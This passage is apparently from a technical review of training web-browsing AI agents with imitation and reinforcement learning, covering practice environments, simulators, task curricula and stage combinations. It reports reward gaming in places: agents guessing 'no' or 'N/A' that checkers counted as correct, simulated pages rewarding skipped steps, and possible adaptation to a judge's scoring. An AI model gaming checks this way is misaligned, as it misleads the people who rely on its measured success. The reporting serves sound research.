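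The main measure, compliance, is how closely the agent reproduced the protective actions of privacy-minded users and the convenient actions of the others. TIPO scored 46.2, SFT 36.9 and DPO 31.9, so standard preference training (DPO) made the 3-billion-parameter agent less responsive to preferences on this measure. The untrained model scored 40.7, but only because it chose convenience for nearly everyone. On a second measure, of actions that suit the wrong kind of user, the untrained model scored 83.7, DPO 30.7 and TIPO 22.7 (lower is better).

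TIPO's advantage in telling the two users apart was less certain. It behaved differently for them in 66.7% of test tasks, compared with 59.3% for DPO. These percentages fit a test set of 27 tasks, in which case the difference would be two tasks. Lin and colleagues also measured success by how well each step matched the human recording. All the trained agents scored about 65%, which suggests that learning privacy preferences didn't weaken their basic skills. This measure doesn't show how often they would have finished a task on a real phone.

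## Practice websites and practice tasks

Several of the preference methods above work only if the agent can return a website to an earlier state. Whole-session RL similarly needs an environment that can reset. GRPO compares several attempts at one task, and the comparison is fair only if every attempt starts from the same state. If the first of eight attempts books the last suitable hotel room, the other seven fail however well they act.

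A practice environment also has to run many sessions at once. In WebGym, Bai and colleagues collected 1,800 sessions, averaging 13.2 steps, in about 30 minutes, using 128 processors for the browsers and 24 H100 GPUs for the model. With 64 processors, the job took 48.6 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for a system in which browsers wait for one another. Parallel sessions need separate copies of the site. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), Wei and colleagues' GRPO project let several agents share one server, where they could interfere with each other and make training unstable.

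Finally, training needs a way to score each session, and scoring is easiest when the team controls the site's database. The four kinds of environment in use meet these needs to different degrees.

| Environment | Cost | Realism | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Nothing to build, but slow pages and constant upkeep | Complete | Blocked browsers, outdated tasks, actions that nobody can undo |
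| Self-hosted sites | Heavy servers, slow resets | Working software, but few sites | Too few tasks, or tasks too hard to learn from |
| Recorded, rebuilt or generated sites | Work by coding agents, plus checking | From exact recordings to rough imitations | Broken links, missing functions, impossible tasks |
| Learned simulators | A call to a large model for every action | Plausible text | Invented pages, errors that build up |

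### The live web

Yang and colleagues showed with OpenWebRL that RL can run directly on live sites, but researchers don't control those sites. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of website replicas, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to the sites had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. These rates vary with the date and presumably with the browsers' network. Bai and colleagues kept a list of sites that refused access and updated it during training, so the agent stopped wasting sessions on them.

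Blocks can also corrupt the training signal. If a site blocks three of eight attempts at the same task, GRPO makes the actions in those three attempts less likely, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

A more basic limit is that an agent practising on real hotel sites makes real bookings, often incorrectly early in training. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, ran up to 300 browsers in parallel and recorded 203,238 sessions for SFT, each on a different website. They told the model proposing the tasks to exclude any that involved registration, login or payment, because the agent couldn't complete them alone and attempting them would be unsafe. Even so, only about 30% of the recorded steps remained after filtering for sessions that finished properly and succeeded.

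The live benchmarks are also biased toward information-seeking tasks. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that three agents in a *WebHarbor* comparison could all validly attempt, 128 were only requests for information.

### Self-hosted sites

On WebArena's self-hosted sites, an agent can delete a customer's account or spam the forum without harming anyone, and a program can check the result. But WebArena has only a handful of sites, and resetting them is slow and expensive.

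A fixed set of tasks can also be too hard to learn from. In the PAE project, Zhou and colleagues found that a small agent trained by SFT completed 1.4% of the tasks on WebArena's forum and 5.8% in its shop. When they read the sessions, they found that about half of the successes were guesses, in which the agent answered "no" or "N/A" to an impossible task and the checking program counted this as correct. They estimated the true success rate at below 2%, which left RL with almost nothing to reinforce, so they rewrote the tasks on both sites to be easier.

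*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes WebArena as not ready for RL because it lacks scalable data collection and resets. The paper's own GRPO agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 6.1% on WebArena-Lite after 80,000 real steps. RL on WebArena is evidently difficult, but it can work, since Wei and colleagues reached 44.8% with GRPO on the same model and benchmark. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, because SFT alone scored 5.5% in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' project and 20.6% in Wei and colleagues' comparison.

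### Recorded and generated sites

One way to get many controllable sites is to record real ones. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) saved all the traffic between browser and website while an agent did a task, then replayed the responses offline. Requests contain timestamps and session codes that change on every visit, so the replay finds no matching response. Their system compares the unmatched requests with the recording, works out which parts vary and writes rules to ignore them. This produced 15,600 recorded environments. A recording looks exactly like the original, but it can't supply pages that nobody recorded, and it is poorly suited to tasks that change something, such as filling a basket.

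For such tasks, Kar and colleagues had a coding agent write about 2,800 sites from scratch. For each site, they gave the agent a skill to cover, such as picking dates, along with one of 1,160 subject areas and one of 961 visual styles. Without assigned subjects and styles, the sites looked much alike. Hosting the sites locally cut the time per browser action from about 1.5 seconds to 50–150 milliseconds, but RL as a whole became only 30–40% faster, so most of the time evidently goes into other work, such as running the model.

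Sites that a model writes in one go often don't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites, including shops, banks and clinics, and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Typical defects include a checkout link that leads nowhere, a price of "TBD", a product that costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page, and an "Add to cart" button that doesn't respond. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete.

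With GRPO and a perfect judge, the agent would learn nothing from more than half of its sessions on these sites. An imperfect judge would be worse, because any pass it gave on an impossible task would be false.

Zhang and colleagues therefore repair the sites before training. Simple programs check for basic faults, such as links without a target. Language models check for subtler faults, and a search tries to find a working sequence of actions for each task. The system repairs the faults it finds and checks again. This takes about 18 minutes per site, reduces the defects to 3.3 and makes 94.8% of tasks feasible. People completed 91.4% of tasks on the repaired sites, compared with 36.9% before. A very small agent trained on the repaired sites by RL completed 58.7% of tasks on unseen generated sites. Without the feasibility check, the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

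### WebHarbor's replicas

WebHarbor required more labor. Over about five months, 57 volunteers worked with coding agents to rebuild the 153 real websites used in the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks and write 3,518 tasks for them.

Amazon is too large to copy in full, so the team builds only the parts the tasks need. Each task specifies where it starts and ends, what the web agent must be able to see, which actions it takes and what those actions should change. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser, notes its layout, links and controls, and writes a working copy with its own database and images. It then tries each task on the copy. Wherever it gets stuck, it adds the missing page, form or data, resets the site and starts again, until every task works from beginning to end. The copies also include items that almost meet the task's requirements, so that the web agent can't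 succeed by picking the only item on offer. In the hotel example, these might be a non-refundable double room or a refundable one at €160.

Coding agents alone weren't reliable enough at copying websites. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. A coding agent can overlook these defects because it doesn't encounter them in its own run through the task, but a half-trained agent strays from the intended route and runs into them. Human reviewers compared each copy with the original, carried out every task and sent the faults back for repair. Each site needed two or three rounds of one to two hours each, which comes to roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole collection.

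Replica sites let agents practise tasks that are hardly possible on real ones. Of the 3,518 tasks, 1,117 require logging in, 1,253 make a lasting change and 448 are bookings or other transactions. On a real hotel site, eight attempts at the Lisbon task would require an account, a payment card and someone to cancel up to eight bookings, and the site might well lock the account before the attempts were finished. In a replica, the room, the account and the money exist only in a local database, which resets in less than seven seconds on average.

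The replicas' interactive maps and live tickers are approximate or static. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on copies of WebVoyager's sites than on the originals. The WebHarbor team attributes this to the absence of blocks and outdated content, but the copies may be easier in some ways. Still, the agents ranked in the same order on both, and a small agent trained on the replicas performed well on live sites.

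### Simulators that predict the next page

A learned simulator does away with the website. A language model, called a world model, reads the current page and the agent's action, and writes the page that should come next. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, built one by fine-tuning GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on recorded browsing. Since most actions leave most of the page unchanged, the model learns to describe only the change and then applies it to the current page. For the hotel task, one training step would go like this:

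1. The system takes a task and a page from a recorded session. The page can come from the middle of the session, such as a list of Lisbon hotels.
2. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has already had SFT, writes its reasoning and an action, say clicking "Free cancellation".
3. The world model predicts the change (the list now shows only refundable rooms) and writes out the new page.
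4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to five actions.
5. A model decides whether the imagined session completed the task and gives it 1 or 0.
6. The system replaces a random half of the imagined sessions with recorded expert sessions, calculates the advantages and updates the agent.

The update uses group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that clips whole sessions instead of single tokens. For a session whose responses $y$ contain $|y|$ tokens, the probability ratio is

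$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

If a 400-token session has become 55 times as likely since the agent produced it, $s$ is about 1.01. The exponent keeps long sessions from reaching the clipping limit merely because they contain more tokens.

| Agent | WebArena (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT agent that DynaWeb starts from | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| WebRL, as tested by Ding and colleagues | 26.7 | 32.6 |
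| DynaWeb, world model without fine-tuning | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| DynaWeb | 31.0 | 38.7 |

The WebVoyager figures leave out sites that the team couldn't reach. The paper also gives DynaWeb's WebVoyager score as 35.4% in another table, without explaining the difference. The quality of the simulator matters a great deal, since a world model that hadn't been fine-tuned brought no gain on live sites.

When the world model predicts a page that the real website wouldn't show, training can reward mistakes or penalize correct actions. Suppose the agent clicks "Reserve" without entering the guest's name, and the world model produces a confirmation page. The session may pass, and training then makes skipping the form more likely. If the agent correctly filters the Lisbon list but the world model returns hotels in Porto, the session fails and training makes the correct click less likely.

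Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted page. Ding and colleagues found that 97% of predictions were right when an action changed only part of the page. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and 12% of the predictions for those actions were completely wrong. Together, these rates imply that about 6% of steps go wrong. If errors are independent, roughly 27% of five-step sessions and 62% of fifteen-step sessions would contain at least one error. This fits the team's finding that imagined sessions of four or five steps worked best.

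DynaWeb avoids live browsing during RL, but it relies on recordings of real browsing to train both the world model and the agent. Agents trained only on imagined sessions ended up worse than the SFT agent, while those trained with about 40% real sessions ended up much better.

In DreamGym, a system by Chen and colleagues, the simulator receives the task, the session so far and similar past experiences from a growing store, then reasons before predicting the next page and the reward. It writes each page as a clean list of its contents, without layout or code. Without the reasoning step, its pages contained more invented content, and the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. Without the session history, its pages contradicted one another more often.

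The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with GRPO. The count of real steps excludes the recordings that trained the simulator.

| Practice during RL | Real steps | WebShop (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 9.7 |

On WebShop, a single shop with regular pages, simulated practice nearly matched practice in the real environment, and a short real stage afterwards added 11 points. The WebArena-Lite result is much weaker. Simulated practice led real practice by only 3 points, or five tasks, and the baseline was poor. Across all models and RL methods, purely simulated practice reached 9.1–14.5% on WebArena-Lite, although the paper's text puts the success rates above 30%. The evidence better supports using DreamGym as inexpensive preparation for RL in a real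 environment.

### Where the tasks come from

RL needs many tasks, however good the practice website is. WebArena-Lite has only about a thousand training instructions, so Qi and colleagues designed WebRL to generate more from the agent's failures. After each phase of training, a model takes instructions that the agent failed to carry out and writes variations on them, some more complicated and some simpler (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *AutoGLM*). The critic filters out unsuitable variations, and the rest become tasks for the next phase, where a trained judge scores the agent's attempts. If the agent can't book the Lisbon room, for example, it might next have to find the cheapest refundable room without booking it. A sequence of tasks matched to the agent's growing ability is called a curriculum.

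WebRL raised Llama 3.1 8B from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite in 2024, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. About 16 points of that 38-point gain came from SFT and the other 22 from the RL stage, though how much of the 22 came from the curriculum is unknown. The score also depends on the harness. Wang and colleagues reported a lower figure for WebRL, which they got by running the released model in their own harness.

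Tasks a model invents may be impossible. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk in WebGym by deriving new tasks from existing ones. A model lists the facts a correct result must satisfy and sorts them into groups. For example, one task asks for an upcoming concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner. Its nine facts fall into three groups, covering the concert's eligibility, the pianist and the event details. Dropping one or two groups gives five easier tasks, such as finding only the pianist's details. These easier tasks are well defined if the original task is.

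The resulting pool has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, but 20 of the sites account for about half of the tasks, and around 80% of the tasks are easy. The pool also includes tasks from Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, so anyone who plans to test on either benchmark has to remove its tasks before training.

The pool was large enough for Bai and colleagues to test which tasks help most. The table gives each version's highest success rate on 1,167 tasks from websites absent from training. These peak rates slightly overstate every version's performance.

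| Training tasks | Peak success (%) |
|---|---|
| Mostly medium and hard, half of the subject areas removed | 31.0 |
| Mostly medium and hard, all subject areas | 34.5 |
| Easy only | 36.9 |
| All difficulties, in their natural proportions | 38.2 |
| The same, with shorter step limits | 42.9 |

Variety in training helped, but when training focused on harder tasks, the agent's success on new sites began to fall after about 36,000 sessions. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition, because the pool contains relatively few hard tasks and the agent kept seeing the same ones.

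DreamGym's results seem to suggest the opposite. Its simulator also writes new tasks, which are harder variations of the tasks with the highest variance in reward, those the agent completes about half the time. Without these new tasks, success fell by 6.6 points on WebShop and 6.0 on WebArena-Lite. The results probably differ because DreamGym keeps producing new tasks at the right level, while WebGym's agent had to reuse a limited stock. Difficult tasks therefore seem to help only as long as the agent keeps getting new ones.

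Practice tasks hard enough for the strongest models are already running short. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed 87% of WebHarbor's test tasks when scored by the checking programs and 95% when scored by a judge. A model that rarely fails such tasks learns little from GRPO on them. The tasks remain hard for small agents, and the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on WebHarbor passed only 30% when scored by the same programs.

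## How the stages are combined

Most teams train a small agent with SFT first, then switch to RL once it succeeds occasionally. The timing of the switch matters because demonstrations cost money and too much imitation may make the model harder to improve.

### When to switch from imitation to RL

For *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), a team from ServiceNow Research and several Montreal institutions trained agents in 1,370 different configurations. A large teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, attempted tasks from MiniWoB++ and WorkArena, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate its successful sessions. The team saved copies of the student at regular intervals during SFT and started separate GRPO runs from them. If a run leaves SFT at step $t_b$, its total computing cost is

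$$C(t_b) = C_{\text{SFT}}(t_b) + C_{\text{RL}}.$$

The SFT term includes the cost of the teacher's sessions, even the failed ones that never reach the student.

On MiniWoB++ tasks not used in training, pure SFT reached its best success rate after about 11 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Runs that switched from SFT to RL partway matched that rate after about 6 exaFLOPs, or 55% of the compute. The best time to switch was early in SFT, but not at the very start.

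Much of this saving comes from running the 70-billion-parameter teacher less, so a team that already has good demonstrations would save less. Each RL curve is the average of the best two of ten runs. The researchers compared these curves with an SFT run from the top tenth of the SFT runs, which keeps the comparison fair, but someone who trains an agent only once shouldn't expect to do as well.

The table shows final success rates in percent. "Familiar" tasks are training tasks with new details, such as a different date to enter, and "unseen" tasks did not appear in training.

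| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, unseen | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Student, RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Student, SFT only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Student, SFT then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

On MiniWoB++, where a good agent needs only two to five steps, the student slightly overtook its teacher. On unseen WorkArena tasks, RL added just 2.4 points to SFT. Each of the two scores has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the gain could easily be chance, and the student still finished 15 points behind the teacher. A second student, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained 4.0 points there, again with large errors. (The team trained it with filtered cloning, which was more stable for this model than GRPO.)

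The Llama agents never completed 14 of WorkArena's 33 kinds of task, including some that involve sorting or filtering lists. The team attributes this to the teacher's limits and the lack of rewards. These causes compound, because when the teacher can't do a task, the student has no demonstrations of it to learn from and rarely earns a first reward.

### How SFT changes the best RL settings

RL has many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of sessions per update, and the best value of one often depends on the others. Testing every combination several times would cost too much. The ServiceNow team instead tried random combinations of ten settings and analysed the results with a bootstrap, a statistical method that repeatedly resamples data already collected. To judge a setting such as whether to use a curriculum, it works as follows:

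1. Draw a sample of the completed runs at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. Give runs with rarely tried values a higher chance, so that common values don't win merely by having more attempts.
2. Find the best run in the sample and credit a win to the value it used, say "no curriculum". Also note the best score for each value.
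3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of wins estimates how likely a value is to belong to the best configuration, and the spread of the best scores gives a 95% confidence interval.

Using the best run lets each value be judged alongside settings that suit it. A larger batch, for example, may look bad on average only because most runs paired it with the wrong learning rate. But a few top runs then decide most of the results. In an ordinary bootstrap, any given run appears in about 63% of the samples, so the best run overall wins at least that often. The team didn't repeat configurations, so the method can't distinguish a good configuration from a lucky run. The team acknowledges that a more thorough search could change its conclusions.

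The bootstrap analysis suggests that several settings should change after SFT. A curriculum that favours partly mastered tasks helped a model without SFT but hurt one with it, probably by making it spend too much time on the hardest tasks. Error messages after invalid actions also helped only the model without SFT. Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, helped after SFT, but the raw reward worked better without SFT.

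The best discount rate also changed, from above 0.9 for models with little or no SFT to around 0.5 for those with a lot. At 0.9, a reward five steps away keeps 59% of its value, compared with 3% at 0.5. A team that tunes RL on a model without SFT and adds SFT later may therefore end up with the wrong settings.

### What each stage contributes

OpenWebRL has the clearest published scores for each stage on live websites. Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B, trained it to imitate 412 sessions by a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, and then trained it further with GRPO.

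| Model | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) | DeepShop (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| 4B, after SFT | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| 4B, after RL | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| 235B teacher | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |

SFT added 12.7 points to the average and RL another 16.4. SFT left the student about ten points below its teacher, and RL then raised it to six points above. A larger version, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 48.0% to 56.7% after SFT and 68.7% after RL, by which point its initial lead over the smaller model had almost disappeared.

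RL worked better after SFT, so the two gains aren't independent. When Yang and colleagues ran RL without SFT first, the model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web improved but stayed about ten points below that of the model trained with SFT and then RL. On the benchmark's hard tasks, RL added 22.3 points after SFT and only 2.3 without it.

Yang and colleagues also ran far more teacher sessions than the 412 they kept as demonstrations. The teacher made four attempts at each of 15,601 tasks, for about 62,000 sessions, compared with roughly 54,000 in the RL stage. The demonstrations came from one subset of those tasks, so a team that wanted only them would need fewer sessions. Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful session for each task in that subset and capped the number of tasks per website, which left demonstrations from 70 sites.

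Wei and colleagues compared three starting points for their multi-turn GRPO on WebArena-Lite, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Starting point | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 6.1 | Slightly lower |
| Ordinary SFT | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 24.5 | 30.3 |

Without SFT, the model often wrote incomplete actions, such as a click with no target, and rarely earned a reward. Wei and colleagues think this is why RL failed. For the version with long reasoning, a stronger model added detailed reasoning to the demonstrations. The resulting agent performed better before RL than the agent trained without this reasoning, but worse after RL.

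RL without SFT worked in some of these projects and failed in others, roughly in line with how often the untrained model already succeeded. It worked for Qwen3-VL-4B on Online-Mind2Web, which started at 32%, and for both of the ServiceNow team's students on familiar MiniWoB++ tasks, where they started at about 30%. It produced no gain on familiar WorkArena tasks, where the students started at 5% and 8%, or on WebArena-Lite, where Qwen2.5 3B started at 6%. These results don't establish a precise threshold, because the environments differ in many other ways and the Llama student rose from 4.2% to 11.5% on unseen WorkArena tasks.

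### When more imitation hurts

SFT makes a model more competent before RL, but more SFT can also lead to a worse result after RL. Yang and colleagues ran the same RL from four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. One had no SFT, one had made a single pass over the 412 demonstrations, one had made three passes over them, and one had made three passes over about 1,900 demonstrations. All three versions with SFT finished ahead of the one without. The version trained on about 1,900 demonstrations was relatively strong at the start of RL, but it soon stopped improving and finished below the version that had made three passes over 412.

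The larger set was also less carefully selected and covered a broader mix of tasks, so the experiment changed both the amount and the quality of the data. Comparing the 412 demonstrations with 1,900 chosen by the same rules would isolate the effect of quantity. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Wei and colleagues report using 9,460 demonstrations for ordinary SFT, and RL still raised the success rate of their 3-billion-parameter agent by 13.9 points and that of their 8-billion-parameter agent by 24.2 points.

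The result for long reasoning is also uncertain. The final scores of 33.9% and 30.3% differ by six tasks out of 165, which could be due to chance. The gap in improvement is larger (13.9 points against 5.8), but Wei and colleagues tested this on only one small model.

### When RL needs an expert's help

SFT can also leave a model without enough competence for RL. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to do tasks on WebArena's sites and write an instruction for a human user at every step. The agent pointed at buttons and links by either choosing numbered marks on the screenshot or giving pixel coordinates.

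With numbered marks, SFT raised the share of valid outputs from 19% to about 97%, but the success rate fell from 8.0% to 6.9% (from 14 to 12 of the 174 test tasks). The agent had learned to write valid actions, but also to declare tasks finished too early. Wei and colleagues had suspected that RL failed on their untrained model because its actions were malformed, but here RL stalled even after SFT had fixed the format.

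Gan and colleagues tried ten versions of plain GRPO, with different rewards, curricula and penalties, and none brought a lasting gain. One run seemed to improve by 24 points, but a temporary stand-in for the judge had inflated its scores, and its success rate was only 6% in a proper evaluation. These runs weren't a controlled experiment, since most came before the team settled on its scoring system, and scores were measured on changing batches of training tasks.

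The main obstacle was groups in which every attempt failed. When the SFT agent attempted each test task six times, it solved only 14.4% of the tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 4.9% per attempt, so it would have solved about 26% if all tasks had been equally hard. The successes were concentrated on a few tasks, and GRPO had nothing to learn from on most of the others.

To give these groups some successes, the team ran GPT-5.5 twice on each of the 407 training tasks and kept its successful sessions, which covered 139 tasks. For each of those tasks, the team grouped the one or two successful GPT-5.5 sessions with six attempts by the agent. It calculated advantages as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If a group had two GPT-5.5 sessions and all six of the agent's attempts failed, the mean reward was 0.25, so each GPT-5.5 session got an advantage of +0.75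 and each failed attempt got −0.25. The update therefore made GPT-5.5's actions more likely and the agent's failed ones less likely.

The agent's success rate with numbered marks rose from 6.9% to 13.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 1.1 to 11.5 points. The share of tasks it solved at least once in six attempts also rose, from 14.4% to 21.3%, so the gain did not come only from greater consistency on tasks it could already do. With pixel coordinates, the same method raised the success rate from 7.5% to 8.0%, a gain of one task. Each result comes from a single training run.

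This method is partly imitation, because the added successes come from another model. The main comparison doesn't include a control agent fine-tuned on the same GPT-5.5 sessions without RL, so it can't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from better demonstrations.

### Competence and variety

The common explanation for these results is that RL needs an agent that sometimes succeeds and tries different approaches. Without enough SFT, the agent has no successes for RL to reinforce. More SFT improves competence, but it also teaches the agent to behave like the demonstrator, so after too much SFT its attempts are all alike.

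There is fairly strong evidence that RL needs an agent that is already competent. RL struggled from weak starting points in several independent projects, as expected from GRPO's arithmetic. However, how competent the agent needs to be must depend on the task and the method. No single success rate can serve as the threshold, because GRPO gets less training signal from an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and fails the rest than from one that solves every task 5% of the time.

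The evidence about variety is much more indirect. Wei and colleagues suggest that long reasoning made their agent too predictable, and Yang and colleagues suggest that heavier imitation made theirs less adaptable, but these are hypotheses about why scores stopped rising. The ServiceNow team did measure entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It fell sharply at the start of SFT and then declined slowly. But RL worked better after some SFT than after none, so losing entropy isn't always harmful. The drop may mostly reflect the agent no longer considering useless actions.

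A direct test would start RL from two agents with the same single-attempt success rate but different success rates over several attempts. If variety matters, the agent that solves more tasks over several attempts should improve more. None of these warm-start comparisons holds the single-attempt success rate fixed.

### Learning from consequences before RL

SFT doesn't show the agent what happens when it chooses differently from the demonstrator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this information without using rewards. At each page in a demonstration, the model proposes several alternative actions, and the system carries them out and records the pages that follow. The result can be an error message, an empty list or a page about something else.

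They use these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent first learns to predict the next page $s'$ from the current page $s$ and an action $a$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a),$$

and then goes through ordinary SFT. Unlike in DynaWeb, the model that predicts pages is the agent itself, and nobody uses its predictions as a practice website. The purpose is to teach it how websites respond.

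In self-reflection, the model compares the page that followed the demonstrated action with those that followed the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the demonstrated action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action together. For example, the model might explain that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but exceeds the shopper's $20 budget, while a $15 blue one is within it.

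With Llama 3.1 8B, plain imitation scored 47.3% on WebShop, world modelling 58.6% and self-reflection 58.2%. These last two methods beat imitation trained on all the demonstrations while using only an eighth of them. On WebArena-Lite, both methods raised success from 4.9% to 8.5%, or from 8 to 14 tasks. The 4.9% baseline is weak, since supervised fine-tuning of the same model scored 20.6% in Wei and colleagues' comparison.

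Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO with identical settings from each starting point. On WebShop, the agents trained with early experience outperformed the one trained only by imitation, and the agent that started from the raw model did worst. The other two environments were a text-based household simulation and a question-answering task, so the evidence for web agents comes from a single simulated shop. Like the tree search in Agent Q, early experience needs a website that can return to the same page for each alternative action.

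### Feeding RL's successes back into SFT

The stages can also form a loop. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, collected high-scoring sessions from RL, added them to the SFT data, and repeated SFT and RL. An agent that finds a good way to do a task can thus supply its own demonstrations, including for websites where nobody has recorded any.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was tested on 87 tasks from live websites that were not in the training data. On a five-point scale, the untrained model averaged 2.01, RL without SFT 3.09, and the agent from the full loop 3.56. The 0.47-point difference between the last two combines the effects of ordinary SFT and the recycled sessions. The averages exclude blocked sessions, 17 for RL without SFT and 10 for the full loop. WebJudge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the agent could have gained partly by adapting to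 how WebJudge scores.

OpAgent's best-known result, 71.6% on WebArena, came from a system of four modules, three of which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tips written for each website. Guo and colleagues used their own model only to locate the items to click, and the version they used had been through SFT but not RL, so the result doesn't measure this training loop.

### Industrial pipelines

ByteDance runs a larger loop of this kind. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, training starts from the company's general-purpose Seed1.6 model and goes through continual pre-training, SFT and RL. Continual pre-training uses a broad mix of tutorials, videos, recorded sessions and ordinary text, only a small part of which is agent data. SFT uses a much higher proportion of agent data, along with chat and reasoning examples so that the model keeps its general skills.

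After RL, the agent produces new sessions, and a check sorts them into good and bad. The good ones join the SFT data for the next cycle and the rest go into continual pre-training, so even failed sessions add to what the model knows about software. SFT and RL run more often than continual pre-training. With each cycle, the agent should produce a larger share of good sessions. The loop depends heavily on the check, because the next version of the agent will learn to imitate any failed session that the check passes.

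ByteDance also collects human data that includes people's reasons for their actions. Annotators install a recording tool on their own computers and think aloud as they work. In an earlier pilot, annotators tried to add their reasoning after the session, but they could hardly reconstruct what they had been thinking. Experts demonstrate complex tasks, while novices work through unfamiliar software by trial and error or by searching for help. The novices' sessions should contain more of the mistakes and recoveries that clean demonstrations lack.

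ByteDance doesn't compare this cycle with one that leaves out recycled sessions, so the benefit of recycling remains unmeasured. Other teams can't run the comparison themselves because, according to Yang and colleagues' overview of training projects, UI-TARS-2 has no public weights, data or code.

Less is known about the computer-use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yang and colleagues describe the training data and pipelines of proprietary agents as closed. Some of the projects above use these companies' general-purpose models as teachers or components, but they use the dedicated computer-use models only as baselines. In the OpenWebRL comparison, OpenAI's computer-use model averaged 51.3% across the three live benchmarks, and Google's averaged 69.3%. These scores can't show how much imitation preceded RL in either model, or how much each stage contributed.

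## What changes in the agent's behaviour

An agent's success rate can rise because it makes fewer mistakes, notices them sooner or keeps trying longer. To distinguish these causes, researchers have measured how long sessions last, what the agent writes during them and how many different tasks it can solve in repeated attempts.

### Fewer steps, longer reasoning

OpenWebRL (Yang et al.) found that the average session shrank from 14.0 steps and about 10,900 tokens at the start of RL to 8.9 steps and about 7,900 tokens after 80 iterations. Steps fell by 36% and tokens by 28%, so the average step became somewhat longer.

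Several things could have shortened the sessions. During this part of training, the agent earned a reward only if it finished within 15 steps, which favours quick routes. Average session length also falls as the agent fails less, because failed sessions tend to be longer. If successes took 8 steps and failures 20, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% would cut the average from 14 to 11.6 steps even if successful sessions got no shorter. The harness also accepts several browser actions in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing and pressing Enter, so the agent may have learned to bundle its actions. The published figures don't separate these effects.

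To find out which kinds of reasoning grew, the team searched the agent's text on Online-Mind2Web tasks for set phrases. "CAPTCHA" or "403 forbidden" counted as diagnosing a blocked path, and "I've tried" or "previous attempt" counted as summarising progress.

| Kind of step | Share of steps | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a blocked path | 14.2% → 23.7% | 273 → 440 |
| Summarising progress | 14.5% → 21.4% | 332 → 542 |
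| No matching phrase | – | 282 → 325 |

Two other patterns, planning another attempt and checking the user's conditions one by one, also became more common and longer.

The shares grew largely because the sessions got shorter. If all these figures describe the same sessions, the agent diagnosed a blocked path in about 2.0 steps per session before RL and 2.1 after it, and summarised its progress in about 2.0 steps before and 1.9 after. So it did both about as often per session as before, but wrote more each time and took fewer other steps.

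Phrase matching counts what the model writes, but it can't show whether the writing affects the model's actions. An agent might write that a CAPTCHA is in the way and then reload the page, which it would have done anyway. The count also depends on the websites, because agents would mention blocking more often in a week when more sites blocked the browser. Yang and colleagues attributed 51 of the 100 failed sessions they inspected to access and environment problems. A causal test would involve deleting or rewriting a passage and checking whether the next action changed. The closest evidence is the ablation that removed all past reasoning from the context, but it doesn't show which notes matter.

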